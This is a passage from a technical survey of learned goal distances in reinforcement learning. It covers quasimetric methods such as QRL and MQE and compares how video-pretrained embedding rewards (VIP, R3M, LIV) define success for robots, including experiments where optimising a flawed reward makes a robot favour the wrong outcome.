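A success test should count the steps from the current state to the goal. With a threshold of 2, this test accepts the ledge and the top two stairs. A test that counts the steps from the goal to the current state also accepts the floor and the lowest stair. It would also count a broken cup as a success when the goal is an intact cup, because breaking the cup takes only one step.

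The symmetric distance makes this mistake regardless of the order of its arguments. The drop forces the distance from ledge to floor down to 1, and symmetry forces the distance from floor to ledge to match. An agent on the floor therefore counts as having reached the ledge.

A dense reward has a related problem. With five steps left, an agent on the floor that minimises the total symmetric distance stays put, because staying totals 5 and climbing totals 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 8. With the quasimetric, staying totals 25 and climbing totals 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10, so the agent climbs.

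### Quasimetric RL

Wang and colleagues learn the optimal cost with a method they call Quasimetric RL (QRL), which works as follows:

1. Take recorded transitions, each with a state $s$, the next state $s'$ and the cost $c$ of the move.
2. Require $d(s, s') \le c$ for every transition. This is the local constraint.
3. Use a network for $d$ that always obeys the triangle inequality. Any path from $s$ to $g$ then limits $d(s, g)$ to at most the total cost of the path, and the cheapest path sets the tightest limit.
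4. Subject to these limits, make the average of $d(s, g)$ over random pairs of states and goals as large as possible.

They compare this to two objects joined by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut first, and its length is the distance between them. In the ledge example, the drop keeps the distance from ledge to floor at 1, while the distance back can grow to 5, the limit set by the stairs.

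The first recovery theorem shows that QRL finds the optimal cost exactly for almost all pairs it samples if it can choose among all quasimetrics. The optimal cost $d^*$ satisfies every local constraint, and no other permitted quasimetric exceeds it for any pair, so the average distance is largest when $d = d^*$ almost everywhere.

A second theorem covers networks that can only approximate quasimetrics, with a constraint that lets the learned distance for each transition exceed the true one by up to $\epsilon$. If each step has length one, the learned distance is at most $(1 + \epsilon)\,d^*$, and it falls more than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ below this bound for at most a fraction $\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}[d^*]$ of pairs. Keeping that fraction below 5% requires a very small $\epsilon$, about one millionth if goals are 50 steps away on average.

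The experiments use a much looser constraint, which limits the average squared excess over all transitions to $0.25^2$. The weight of a penalty rises while the average is above this limit. Suppose one recorded transition in a thousand is a drop from the ledge. QRL could then learn a distance of 5 steps for the drop instead of 1, the same as for walking down the stairs. This would add only 0.016 to the average, which may be as high as 0.0625. A shortcut that is rare in the recordings can thus disappear from the learned distance.

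### Network heads

A quasimetric model usually consists of an encoder and a *head*, a formula that turns two latents into a distance and can't violate the triangle inequality. The Metric Residual Network (MRN) head has a one-way part and a symmetric part. In the form used by Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, it is

$$d(x, y) = \max_i \max\big(0,\; u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) + \lVert v(x) - v(y) \rVert$$

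where $u$ and $v$ are two sets of network outputs. One number in each is enough for the ledge and the floor. Let $u$ be 4 on the floor and 0 on the ledge, and let $v$ differ by 1. Going up then costs 4 + 1 = 5 and going down costs 0 + 1 = 1.

The symmetric and one-way parts need separate outputs. If $u$ and $v$ were the same numbers, the one-way part could never exceed the symmetric part, so the distance going could never be more than twice the distance returning. The symmetric part also has to be the plain Euclidean distance, because squared distance breaks the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance is 4 for the whole trip but only 1 for each half.

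QRL uses a different head, Interval Quasimetric Embeddings (IQE). For each latent coordinate, IQE draws an interval from the first state's value up to the second's, or no interval if the second value is smaller. It then measures the total length each group of intervals covers, counting overlaps once, and combines the groups' lengths.

The triangle inequality also limits how much a world model's mistakes affect the predicted distance to a goal. QRL trains a small model to output a prediction $\hat z'$ of the next latent $z'$. If the distances from $\hat z'$ to $z'$ and back are both at most $\delta$, then the predicted distance to any goal is off by at most $\delta$. Both distances must be small for this bound to hold. If the model predicts the ledge but the agent lands on the floor, the distance from the prediction to the true latent is only 1. But if the ledge is the goal, the predicted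 distance to it is 0 when the true distance is 5.

### How much does asymmetry contribute?

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach a hilltop. Because of momentum and gravity, travelling from one state to another can take a very different amount of time than travelling back. They divided position and velocity into 160 bins each, which gives 25,600 states, and recorded about 200,000 transitions of a car taking random actions. Agents then had to reach either the hilltop or one of nine other states, from every possible starting state.

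A score of 100 in the table equals the performance of a planner that knows the full dynamics. Q-learning estimates the future reward of each action from recorded transitions. Contrastive RL estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to lead to each goal. All the learned agents were trained to reach many goals.

| Method | Hilltop | Nine other states |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with Euclidean distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
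| Q-learning | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive RL | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Exact shortest paths over the recorded transitions | 69.2 | 75.9 |

The Euclidean version, which is the symmetric control, loses 12 points on the nine other states but nothing on the hilltop, so Wang and colleagues' claim that it does much worse holds only for the varied goals. The loss may not come from symmetry alone, because Euclidean distance also can't represent some symmetric travel times, such as those along three corridors that meet at a junction. A control with a symmetric but more flexible head would separate the effect of symmetry from the effect of this limitation.

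A planning experiment suggests that flexibility matters. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained encoders so that the distance from a state to a goal approximates the discounted number of steps between them. The planner minimises this distance, which is either Euclidean or a quasimetric with an IQE head. The table also includes a standard JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture, the family of world models that includes LeWM), whose encoder learns only from prediction and a term that prevents collapse.

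| Task | Standard JEPA | Euclidean | Quasimetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with a door, small moves | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Wall with a door, large moves | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Random mazes, with inertia | 54% | 49% | 63% |

The quasimetric did better even in the wall tasks, where the true travel time is the same in both directions. Destrade and colleagues suggest that it makes the network more expressive. If so, this may also explain part of the 12-point gap in MountainCar. The evidence isn't strong, since the success rates come from 200 episodes per wall task and 80 maze episodes, and no single difference in success rate between the two distances is far outside the sampling noise. The two versions also used different discount factors and loss settings, which Destrade and colleagues tuned on a separate dataset.

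Both experiments use the learned quasimetric only to estimate progress toward a separately defined goal, so neither tests it as a definition of success. In MountainCar, an agent reaches one of the nine target states if it enters a block of 13 by 13 bins around that state. The block is symmetric, so a car that has rolled slightly past the target still succeeds, even if it would have to swing through the valley again to come back.

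### Larger tasks

In the maze2d benchmark, agents learn from recordings to steer a ball through mazes, and a score of 100 matches a hand-written controller. Averaged over three mazes with random goals, QRL scored 163 and Contrastive RL 151. With the benchmark's single fixed goal in each maze, QRL averaged 142 and Contrastive RL 62. Wang and colleagues point out that the recorded behaviour wasn't aimed at that goal, so its travel times are a poor guide to the best route. In the smallest maze with the fixed goal, however, Contrastive RL scored higher, with 95 to QRL's 72.

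Agents also learned the Fetch tasks by trial and error. With state readings as input, QRL matched Contrastive RL's final performance using about a fifth of the experience on the pushing task and a bit more than a third on the sliding task. DDPG, a common method that alternates between estimating values and improving a policy, worked badly when given a quasimetric head. During training, such a method has to represent the distances to goals under its current, imperfect policy, and these may not form a quasimetric.

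QRL hasn't scaled well to some harder tasks. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in agents with two policies, one that picks subgoals and one that acts to reach them. They changed only the value function that trains the subgoal-picking policy. HIQL uses an ordinary value function, while their own method, OTA, learns one from blocks of several recorded actions instead of single actions.

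| Task | QRL | HIQL | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 76% | 65% | 77% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 12% | 12% | 92% |
| Moving two cubes, from images | 6% | 59% | 65% |
| Drawers, windows and buttons, from images | 5% | 50% | 54% |

Ahn and colleagues say QRL does badly because it stretches distances and enforces constraints at the same time, which is hard to optimise with high-dimensional states. They didn't test this explanation separately. It fits the image tasks better than the humanoid maze, where HIQL does just as badly without this kind of optimisation. OTA does well without a built-in triangle inequality, so good performance evidently doesn't require one.

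### When the same action can have different outcomes

QRL assumes deterministic dynamics. If an action sometimes succeeds by luck, the local constraint treats the lucky transition like any other. In the earlier example from Hartikainen and colleagues, a two-step route succeeds with probability $p$, and a safe route takes three steps. If the recordings contain one lucky trip and QRL meets every constraint, the distance to the goal is 2, even if $p$ is one in a thousand. Destrade and colleagues note that their training loss is also biased in random environments.

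The average number of steps under the best policy does count failures, and it obeys the triangle inequality, but it is infinite whenever the agent has any chance of never arriving. Myers and colleagues propose a *successor distance* that stays finite as long as the agent has some chance of reaching the goal. Imagine that a run continues after each step with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops. Let $p^\pi(g \mid s)$ be the probability that a run from $s$ under policy $\pi$ stops in state $g$. The distance is

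$$d_{\mathrm{SD}}(s, g) = \min_\pi \log \frac{p^\pi(g \mid g)}{p^\pi(g \mid s)}$$

The numerator makes the distance from a goal to itself zero. They also prove that the ratio depends only on $H$, the random number of steps until the agent first reaches $g$, so that

$$d_{\mathrm{SD}}(s, g) = \min_\pi \big(-\log \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{H}]\big)$$

If $H$ is certain, this is $H$ times the constant $\log(1/\gamma)$, so dividing by that constant gives a distance in steps. The second formula also explains the triangle inequality. If an agent goes to $w$ first and then to $g$, the two expectations multiply, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. The best policy does at least as well as this detour, so the distance to $g$ is at most that sum.

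With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.001$, the short route counts as about 68 steps, so the distance to the goal is 3, the length of the long route. How many steps a given risk counts as depends on $\gamma$. A 10% chance of getting stuck counts as 1 extra step if $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 10 if $\gamma = 0.99$. By choosing $\gamma$, the designer therefore helps to decide which states lie within a given number of steps of the goal and whether the agent should risk permanent failure to save time.

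To learn the distance, Myers and colleagues train a network to distinguish states that came later in a recording from random states. The network's score for a state, an action and a goal has the form $c(g) - d(s, a, g)$, where $d$ has an MRN head. After training, they discard $c$ and keep $d$. The distance is defined using the best policy, but the data only provide probabilities under the recorded behaviour, so the learned distance still depends on who made the recordings.

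In a two-dimensional navigation task with random dynamics, the agent reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In the large maze of the AntMaze benchmark, the successor distance reached 68% with one set of recordings and 75% with another, while QRL reached 53% and 52%. AntMaze provides little evidence about randomness because its physics simulation is deterministic. Myers and colleagues compared only small networks, and their theory requires discrete states.

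### Learning over several steps at once

*Multistep quasimetric estimation* (MQE), from Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, uses a related distance, where $e^{-d}$ is proportional to the value of pursuing the goal. An ordinary one-step update would pull $e^{-d((s,a),\,g)}$ toward $\gamma\, e^{-d(s',\,g)}$, where $s'$ is the next state. MQE instead picks a waypoint $w$ that lies $k$ steps later in the recording, and uses the target

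$$\gamma^{k}\, e^{-d(w,\, g)}$$

Information about a distant goal then travels back many steps in a single update. The number $k$ is random, but a fixed share of updates use $k = 1$ to keep neighbouring states consistent.

MQE also trains the distance from a state $s$ to the pair $(s, a)$, the same state with an action chosen, to be zero for every action. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $s$ to the goal is then no greater than the distance from any such pair, so the state is worth at least as much as its best action. The distances must be asymmetric to distinguish between actions. If the distance from $(s, a)$ back to $s$ were also zero, every action in a state would be equally far from every goal, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

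Zheng and colleagues prove that in a small environment whose recordings cover every state and action, the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded one. QRL's guarantee is stronger because it concerns the optimal cost. In a giant maze with a humanoid robot and only short recordings, MQE succeeded 26.5% of the time. With the same quasimetric head but only one-step updates, it never succeeded, so the triangle inequality wasn't enough to connect the short recordings.

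They report a tenfold improvement over earlier methods on some tasks, including this one. But on a task of the same name, Ahn and colleagues measured 28% for HIQL and 79% for OTA, so the size of the improvement may depend on how each method was set up.

In tests on a real robot arm, a goal image could show the result of up to four pick-and-place actions, but each recording contained only one. MQE made more progress than the other methods as the number of objects grew. Only MQE and one earlier method ever completed the two hardest tasks, which were placing four objects and opening a drawer to put an object inside.

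### Missing routes and acceptable departures

QRL assigns a long distance where the recordings show no route. If they show agents dropping off the ledge but never climbing the stairs, nothing limits the distance from floor to ledge, and QRL pushes it up. The agent then acts as if the ledge were almost out of reach, although the stairs are there. Myers and colleagues recorded their navigation data in one direction only, and the learned routes followed that direction. An asymmetry in a learned distance can therefore come from which routes were recorded, even if the environment has no such asymmetry.

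A network can also fill gaps correctly. In MountainCar, QRL scored higher than exact shortest paths over the same recorded transitions, so it must have inferred some connections that the recordings lacked. The recovery theorems don't establish when such inferences are right.

Even a perfect quasimetric gives only the distance to one exact state. In the sliding task, a user cares about the puck, but QRL requires a complete goal state. Wang and colleagues filled in the puck's target position and set all the other numbers to zero, which may not describe any position the arm can take. The benchmark ignored those numbers when checking for success. If it had instead used a threshold on the learned distance, the arbitrary zeros would have been part of the goal.

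QRL does let a person list which departures are acceptable. For the hilltop, Wang and colleagues added an artificial state $G$ to represent the range of positions and velocities that count as the top. Whenever a recorded move ended in this range, they added a transition from that end state to $G$, adding 240 transitions in total. The distance from a state to $G$ then measures how far it is to the nearest acceptable state.

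This addition is safe because the new transitions only go one way. Suppose a user accepts a cup at either end of a long shelf. If the distance were symmetric, each end would be close to $G$ and $G$ would be close to each end, so by the triangle inequality the two ends would be close to each other. An agent told to move the cup from the left end to the right would then start with a small distance to its goal, even though it still had to move the cup the length of the shelf.

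## What does a robot count as success when its distance is learned from human video?

Most of the learned distances so far come from recordings of the agent itself in the environment where it will work. Making such recordings on a real robot is slow and expensive. Videos of people doing housework are plentiful and show how a scene changes as someone works toward a result. Several groups have therefore trained an encoder on human video and used it to give a robot an *embedding-distance reward*, a reward computed from the distance between the encoded camera image and the encoded goal image. The robot never appears in the training videos, so which states count as close to the goal depends on what the encoder learned from human hands.

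Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, VIP, in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They trained it on about 72,000 short clips (4.3 million frames) from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos.

### Value learning without actions

VIP treats each clip as a record of someone pursuing a goal, and the clip's last frame $g$ as the goal image. The reward is −1 for every frame before the goal and 0 at the goal, so the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of frames left. Learning this value from a fixed set of recordings is offline reinforcement learning, which normally requires the person's actions, and a video doesn't contain them.

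Ma and colleagues start from an objective in which a policy over human actions maximises its return, minus a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour. Fenchel duality, a tool from convex optimisation, turns this search over policies into a search over value functions:

$$\min_V \;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(o_0; g)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(r + \gamma V(o'; g) - V(o; g)\big)\Big]$$

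Here $o_0$ is the clip's first frame, and $o$ and $o'$ are two successive frames. No action appears in the formula. If actions have deterministic results, the formula can use the next frame in place of the person's action.

VIP has no separate value network. It sets the value to minus the Euclidean distance in latent space, $V(o; g) = -d(o)$, where $d(o) = \lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert$ and $\phi$ is the encoder. The encoder's task is to make the minimum above as large as possible, which flips the signs. After replacing one expression with an upper bound that is numerically more stable, Ma and colleagues arrive at the loss

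$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(o_0)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\big(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o)\big)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the first frame toward the goal frame, but its weight is only 0.02 because $\gamma = 0.98$. The second term acts on successive frames, and its exponent is zero when $d(o) = 1 + \gamma\, d(o')$, which gives distances of 0, 1, 1.98, 2.94 and so on, counting back from the goal. If the earlier frame is closer to the goal than this, the exponent is positive and the loss rises steeply. VIP therefore pulls the two ends of a clip together while pushing each frame farther from the goal than the next one, which is roughly the opposite of QRL, where states are pushed apart while the distance each step can cover is limited.

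The loss doesn't fix the unit of distance. Suppose that, for a clip of $K$ steps, every distance is $s$ times the discounted number of steps to the goal. The first term is then $s(1 - \gamma^K)$ and the second is $1 - s$, so the total is

$$1 - \gamma^K s$$

This keeps falling as $s$ grows, so something else has to limit the scale, presumably the small weight penalties VIP also uses in training. As with T2G, a threshold on VIP's distance therefore isn't a time limit.

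VIP also draws random sub-clips from each clip and treats the last frame of each sub-clip as a goal. Many of these frames show a hand in mid-air, halfway through a task. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a finished result from an intermediate step, or the state of the objects from the position of the hand.

### R3M and LIV

R3M, by Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, came a few months earlier and also used Ego4D. Its time-contrastive loss takes three frames from one video, in the order $i < j < k$, and a fourth frame from another video. With latents $z_i$, $z_j$, $z_k$ and $z'$, the loss is

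$$-\log \frac{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert}}{e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert} + e^{-\lVert z_i - z_k \rVert} + e^{-\lVert z_i - z' \rVert}}$$

The loss is low when frame $i$ is much closer to $j$ than to the other two. This constrains which frames are nearer, but it doesn't link the distances of successive frames as VIP's loss does. R3M's training objective has two further terms. One trains the latents to predict whether a change between two frames fits a written description of the video, which favours features of the objects that people mention. The other penalises large latents, to keep the representation sparse. R3M was built and tested as a frozen encoder for robots that imitate demonstrations, and the R3M paper didn't use its distance as a reward.

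*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets a user state the goal in words. It combines VIP's loss with a contrastive term that pulls the last frame of a clip toward the encoding of its caption and pushes the last frames of other clips away from that encoding. LIV measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two latents, scaled by a constant, instead of by Euclidean distance. It starts from the weights of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and learns from 90,000 captioned video segments of people working in kitchens.

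LIV's experiments suggest that matching goal frames to captions isn't enough to guide a planner. CLIP's loss does only this matching. Fine-tuning LIV on robot demonstrations with that loss placed goal frames and their captions at almost the same point in latent space, but the similarity of earlier frames to the goal rose and fell unevenly. In a separate planning test in a simulated kitchen, CLIP solved 3.2% of tasks when fine-tuned with its own loss and 15.2% when fine-tuned with LIV's. LIV itself solved 1.3% with a language goal before it had seen any data from that kitchen, and 20.0% after fine-tuning on such data.

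### What VIP's reward adds up to

At each step, VIP's reward is the reduction in distance to the latent goal:

$$R(o_t, o_{t+1}) = d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$$

This looks like potential-based shaping, but shaping adds such differences to a separate task reward, which defines the goal. VIP has no other reward. Over an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, everything in the middle cancels and the total is

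$$d(o_0) - d(o_T)$$

The agent can't change the first frame, so it maximises this total by making the last frame as close to the latent goal as possible. The embedding distance therefore defines the task, because if the designer set the last potential to zero, as the shaping theorem requires, every policy would get the same total and the agent would have no goal.

With discounting, the path matters too. Collecting the terms for each frame gives

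$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(o_t, o_{t+1}) = d(o_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} d(o_t) - \gamma^{T-1} d(o_T)$$

Ma and colleagues make the same point by splitting the reward for each step into a shaping term and a raw distance term with weight $1 - \gamma$. They say the shaping preserves the optimal policy. It does preserve the policy that is optimal for the raw distance reward, but that policy isn't necessarily the one that completes the task most often.

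The weights on the distances $d(o_1)$ to $d(o_T)$ add up to 1. In an episode of 50 steps with $\gamma = 0.98$, the last frame has a weight of 0.37 and the earlier frames share the remaining 0.63. Suppose one policy immediately moves the arm to its pose in the goal image but never touches the drawer it should open, and stays at distance 3. Another works on the drawer for 25 steps at distance 10, then matches the goal exactly for the rest of the episode. The weighted distances are 3 for the first policy and about 4 for the second, so with discounting the policy that leaves the drawer closed scores better. Without discounting, the policy that opens the drawer scores better, since its final distance is 0 and the other's is 3.

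### Human time and robot time

The distance in VIP estimates how long people take to get from one picture to another. A person can unscrew a jar in two seconds with two hands, so pictures of the closed and open jar should be close together. A robot with one gripper may not be able to open the jar at all. The distance still gives that robot useful information about the order of events (the lid turns before it comes off), but little about how much work remains.

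Verghese and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* that people also hesitate, or interrupt one task to do another. If a cook stops to answer the phone, the call adds to the distance between every earlier frame and the finished meal. VIP's loss probably amplifies this effect. When the same picture begins a fast clip in one video and a slow clip in another, the slow clip has more influence, because the exponential in the loss gives most weight to pairs whose second frame is still far from the goal.

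Verghese and Atkeson add that such videos generally show only successful attempts. The training data therefore contain few images of failures, such as a towel left badly folded. The encoder still gives these failures embeddings, and nothing in the loss keeps them away from the embeddings of the successes they resemble.

VIP's distance is also symmetric, so a video of someone cracking an egg also brings the cracked egg close to a goal image of a whole one. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric distance assumes a reversible environment and suggest a quasimetric as a remedy. They saw no harm in practice, but their tasks included opening a sliding door, closing a drawer and folding a towel, all of which a robot can undo.

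### Stronger search in a simulated kitchen

Ma and colleagues tested the distance on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each from three camera views. The goal image was the last frame of a demonstration, taken from the same camera the robot used. At every step, a planner proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions, ran them in the simulator and favoured those that ended closest to the latent goal. Because the simulator itself produced the outcomes, prediction errors did not affect the results.

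With VIP's distance, the planner solved about 30% of the 36 combinations of task and camera. Giving it more candidate sequences raised the success rate to as high as 44%. With the strongest of the other encoders, R3M and an ordinary image classifier, more candidates often made the planner do worse.

More search finds states with a lower distance, so this experiment tests whether a lower distance goes with success. With the other encoders, the planner evidently found states that were close to the goal in latent space but no closer to completing the task. With VIP, a lower distance went with success more often, at least up to the largest search that Ma and colleagues tried. The distance or the planner's short horizon could explain the 56% of runs that still failed. An episode lasted 50 or 100 steps, so a planner looking 12 steps ahead usually had to rank states well short of the goal.

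R3M's latents contain useful information even though its distances are poor. When robots imitated demonstrations using frozen encoders, with no distance involved, the success rate was 55.9% with R3M and 53.6% with VIP. LeWM's mismatch between readable latents and misleading distances thus also occurs with real video.

VIP's loss also did better than a simpler way of learning distance in time. Ma and colleagues trained another encoder on the same videos to minimise the squared one-step error in the value, which was again minus the Euclidean distance. This encoder outperformed all the earlier encoders in the easier version of the tasks, where the arm starts near the object, but it was far less effective than VIP in the harder version, where the arm starts farther away.

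A further test compared VIP's reward with one designed by hand from the simulator's true state. The two were highly correlated for 8 of the 12 tasks on at least one camera view, with $R^2$ as high as .95. The hand-designed reward includes the robot's own pose error as well as the object's, so some of this agreement could come from the arm's pose rather than the object's. The comparison also covers only states that the planner visited. Even with VIP, some of these states had a high embedding reward and a low hand-designed one.

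### Real-robot results

On a real arm, Ma and colleagues recorded about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks (for the drawer, 10 demonstrations and 20 failed attempts). They then trained policies in two ways. Plain imitation copies all recorded actions equally. Reward-weighted imitation multiplies the importance of each action by

$$\exp\big(\tau\, R(o, o')\big)$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the effect, so the policy learns most from the actions that brought the image closest to the goal. The table gives the number of successes in 10 trials.

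| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain | No pretraining, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Push a bottle to a line | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95% interval for six successes runs from about 31% to 83%, and the difference between 9 and 7 successes on the bottle task could easily be chance. But the difference between 9 and 2 on the towel task is hard to explain by chance, and weighting by VIP's reward helped on all four tasks.

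These results show that VIP's distance can be used to identify useful moments in a demonstration, such as grasping the edge of the towel, but not that its lowest values coincide with success. The policy never searched for states with a low distance, because it could only learn actions from the recordings, most of which ended in success.

Ma and colleagues also trained VIP from scratch on the 20 or so recordings for each task, without human video. Policies with this encoder failed every trial, and a safety check stopped almost all of them before they could damage the robot. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Plain imitation with the same encoder also failed every trial, so the latents were useless even as an input, and the experiment can't show how well their distances would have worked as a reward.

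### Optimising toward the wrong object

In all of these tests, a person or the simulator decided whether the robot had succeeded. The distance only guided the robot, and the tests did not require a distance threshold that separated successes from near misses.

Verghese and Atkeson used VIP's reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot, starting from a few demonstrations. Some training runs collapsed because failed attempts earned high rewards. In a cloth-folding task, the reward tracked the robot's position instead of the state of the cloth, and a failed episode still earned reward. Their own method predicts from human video how points on the relevant object should move next. It rewards the robot when the points move in the predicted direction, instead of measuring the distance to a goal image.

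A robot can fail with such a reward because it optimises badly or because the reward favours the wrong outcome. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with an experiment in which a simulated robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a blue cube nearby as a decoy. The robot's reward was LIV's similarity between the final image and the instruction. A second policy, used as a control, learned from the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task. The table totals four training runs with 64 test attempts each.

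| Policy | Red cube stacked | Blue cube stacked | Average LIV similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81 of 256 | 72 of 256 | −0.170 |
| Trained on LIV similarity | 16 of 256 | 177 of 256 | −0.163 |
| Trained on true completion | 226 of 256 | 17 of 256 | −0.177 |

Training on LIV's similarity raised it, so the optimiser worked. But the policy that nearly always stacked the right cube had a lower similarity than the untrained one. The same pattern held in all four runs. In this scene, LIV's reward was higher for stacking the wrong cube than for completing the task, so better optimisation would only have made the robot stack the wrong cube more reliably.

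Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula. If training also penalises departures from the initial policy, the best new policy gives each possible attempt $x$ the probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\, \exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where $r(x)$ is the attempt's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Anyone can check this before training, by scoring the initial policy's attempts and comparing the scores of each kind of failure with the rest.

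Wrong outcomes can also become more common while success rises. In a drawer-opening task with Robometer, a reward model that scores a sequence of images against an instruction, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and openings of the wrong drawer by 10.9, since both replaced attempts that had achieved little. Robometer isn't an embedding distance, but the formula applies to any reward. The rise in success from 30% to 44% that Ma and colleagues reported therefore doesn't rule out an increase in some kinds of failure.

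The LIV experiment is a hard test of that encoder. The images came from a simulator that looks nothing like the videos LIV learned from, and the goal was a sentence. LIV had already done badly with sentence goals in an unfamiliar simulated kitchen. A goal image would at least show a red cube on the block, but the distance might not give enough weight to the cube's colour.

### Cameras and irrelevant details

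For each task, the kitchen experiments used three goal images of the same final state, one from each camera. VIP's reward could agree well with the hand-made reward from one camera and poorly from another. Moving the camera changes how many pixels an object covers and what blocks it from view, and therefore which failures look close to the goal. A user who chooses a camera is therefore helping to define the task, probably without meaning to.

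Ma and colleagues always compared a goal image with attempts seen from the same camera. Comparing images from different cameras should be harder, because the distance would also include the difference in viewpoint. A success threshold chosen for the old camera might no longer work. The ranking of outcomes could change too, because Euclidean distances don't generally all change by the same amount when the goal point moves.

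Some camera views don't show enough for any learned distance to be correct. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes a recording in which a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A front camera shows every step, but the camera on the robot's wrist faces the front of the drawer and doesn't show the placement. Most of the evaluators tested, which were vision-language models and specialised reward models, scored this successful attempt lower from the wrist view. An embedding distance would have the same problem, because if the final image is the same whether or not the opener is in the drawer, the encoder maps both outcomes to one point.

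Goal images also show things the user doesn't care about. The last frame of a demonstration includes the arm wherever the demonstrator left it, so an embedding distance can penalise a robot that completes the task and then moves its arm elsewhere. The arm can also block the camera's view of the result at the end of an attempt.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) deals with this by using the distance only to choose which frame to judge. It searches the whole attempt for the frame most similar to a set of generated success frames, which tends to exclude frames where the arm is in the way. A vision-language model then uses this frame, the first frame and a reference picture to decide whether the robot succeeded.

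### Replacing one goal point with many

A single goal image specifies details that vary between successes, such as the exact position of the arm. For the real-robot tasks, Ma and colleagues used the average encoding of the final frames of all the demonstrations. Averaging reduces the influence of these details, but it can also produce a latent goal that doesn't match the encoding of any successful outcome.

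Suppose a latent space has one dimension, and a user accepts an object at either end of a shelf. The encoder maps these two successes to 0 and 10, and the goal is their average, 5. A distance threshold must be at least 5 to accept either success, so it also accepts everything in between. If the encoder maps a dropped object to 5, that failure has a distance of zero and gets the best possible score.

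More recent proposals identify successes without using the distance. *SRPO* (2025) identifies successful attempts with a separate signal and groups them into clusters. It then scores parts of a failed attempt by their Euclidean distance to the nearest cluster centre, so the distance only ranks the failures.

Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to let the distance decide success as well. Their robot already has a visual encoder as part of its policy and a collection of demonstrations from which the policy learned. The proposal stores the encoding of every successful final frame in a reference bank. For a new final image with encoding $z$, it finds the $k$ nearest entries $u$ in the bank and computes

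$$d_g(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{u} \lVert z - u \rVert^2, \qquad s_g(z) = \exp\big(-d_g(z)/\tau_g\big)$$

where $\tau_g$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An attempt counts as a success if its score reaches a threshold. An optional rule takes the lowest score over the last few frames, so that a passing resemblance doesn't count.

With $k = 1$, the success set is a collection of small balls around the recorded successes. In the shelf example, a distance threshold of 1 accepts objects near 0 and near 10 and rejects the one at 5. With $k = 2$, the problem with averages comes back: the object at 5 scores an average squared distance of 25, while the two true successes score 50 each. If $k$ covers the whole bank of $n$ entries with average $\bar u$, then

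$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} \lVert z - u \rVert^2 = \lVert z - \bar u \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the ranking is exactly the same as with a single average goal. The benefit of the bank therefore depends on keeping $k$ smaller than the number of examples of each acceptable outcome. The bank also treats a detail as irrelevant only if it varied in the demonstrations. If the lighting was the same in all of them, a success under different lighting may be far from every entry.

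Schaffer and colleagues would choose the threshold using successes held out from the bank, then measure false positives on failures and near misses. They aim to accept at least 90% of successes and at most 2% of failures. Even at those rates, the share of accepted attempts that are failures depends on how often the robot succeeds. It is less than 2% if the robot succeeds in 56% of attempts, but slightly more than half if the robot succeeds in only 2%. Training can also raise the false positive rate above 2%, because accepted failures earn reward.

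Schaffer and colleagues have only tested the policy they want to improve. An industrial arm learned from 245 demonstrations to put a small green cube in a container, and it succeeded in 28 of 50 trials. They haven't yet used the reference bank in any experiment, either as a success test or as a reward. The planned near misses include a cube beside the container, the wrong object inside it, and a cube the gripper still holds above it.

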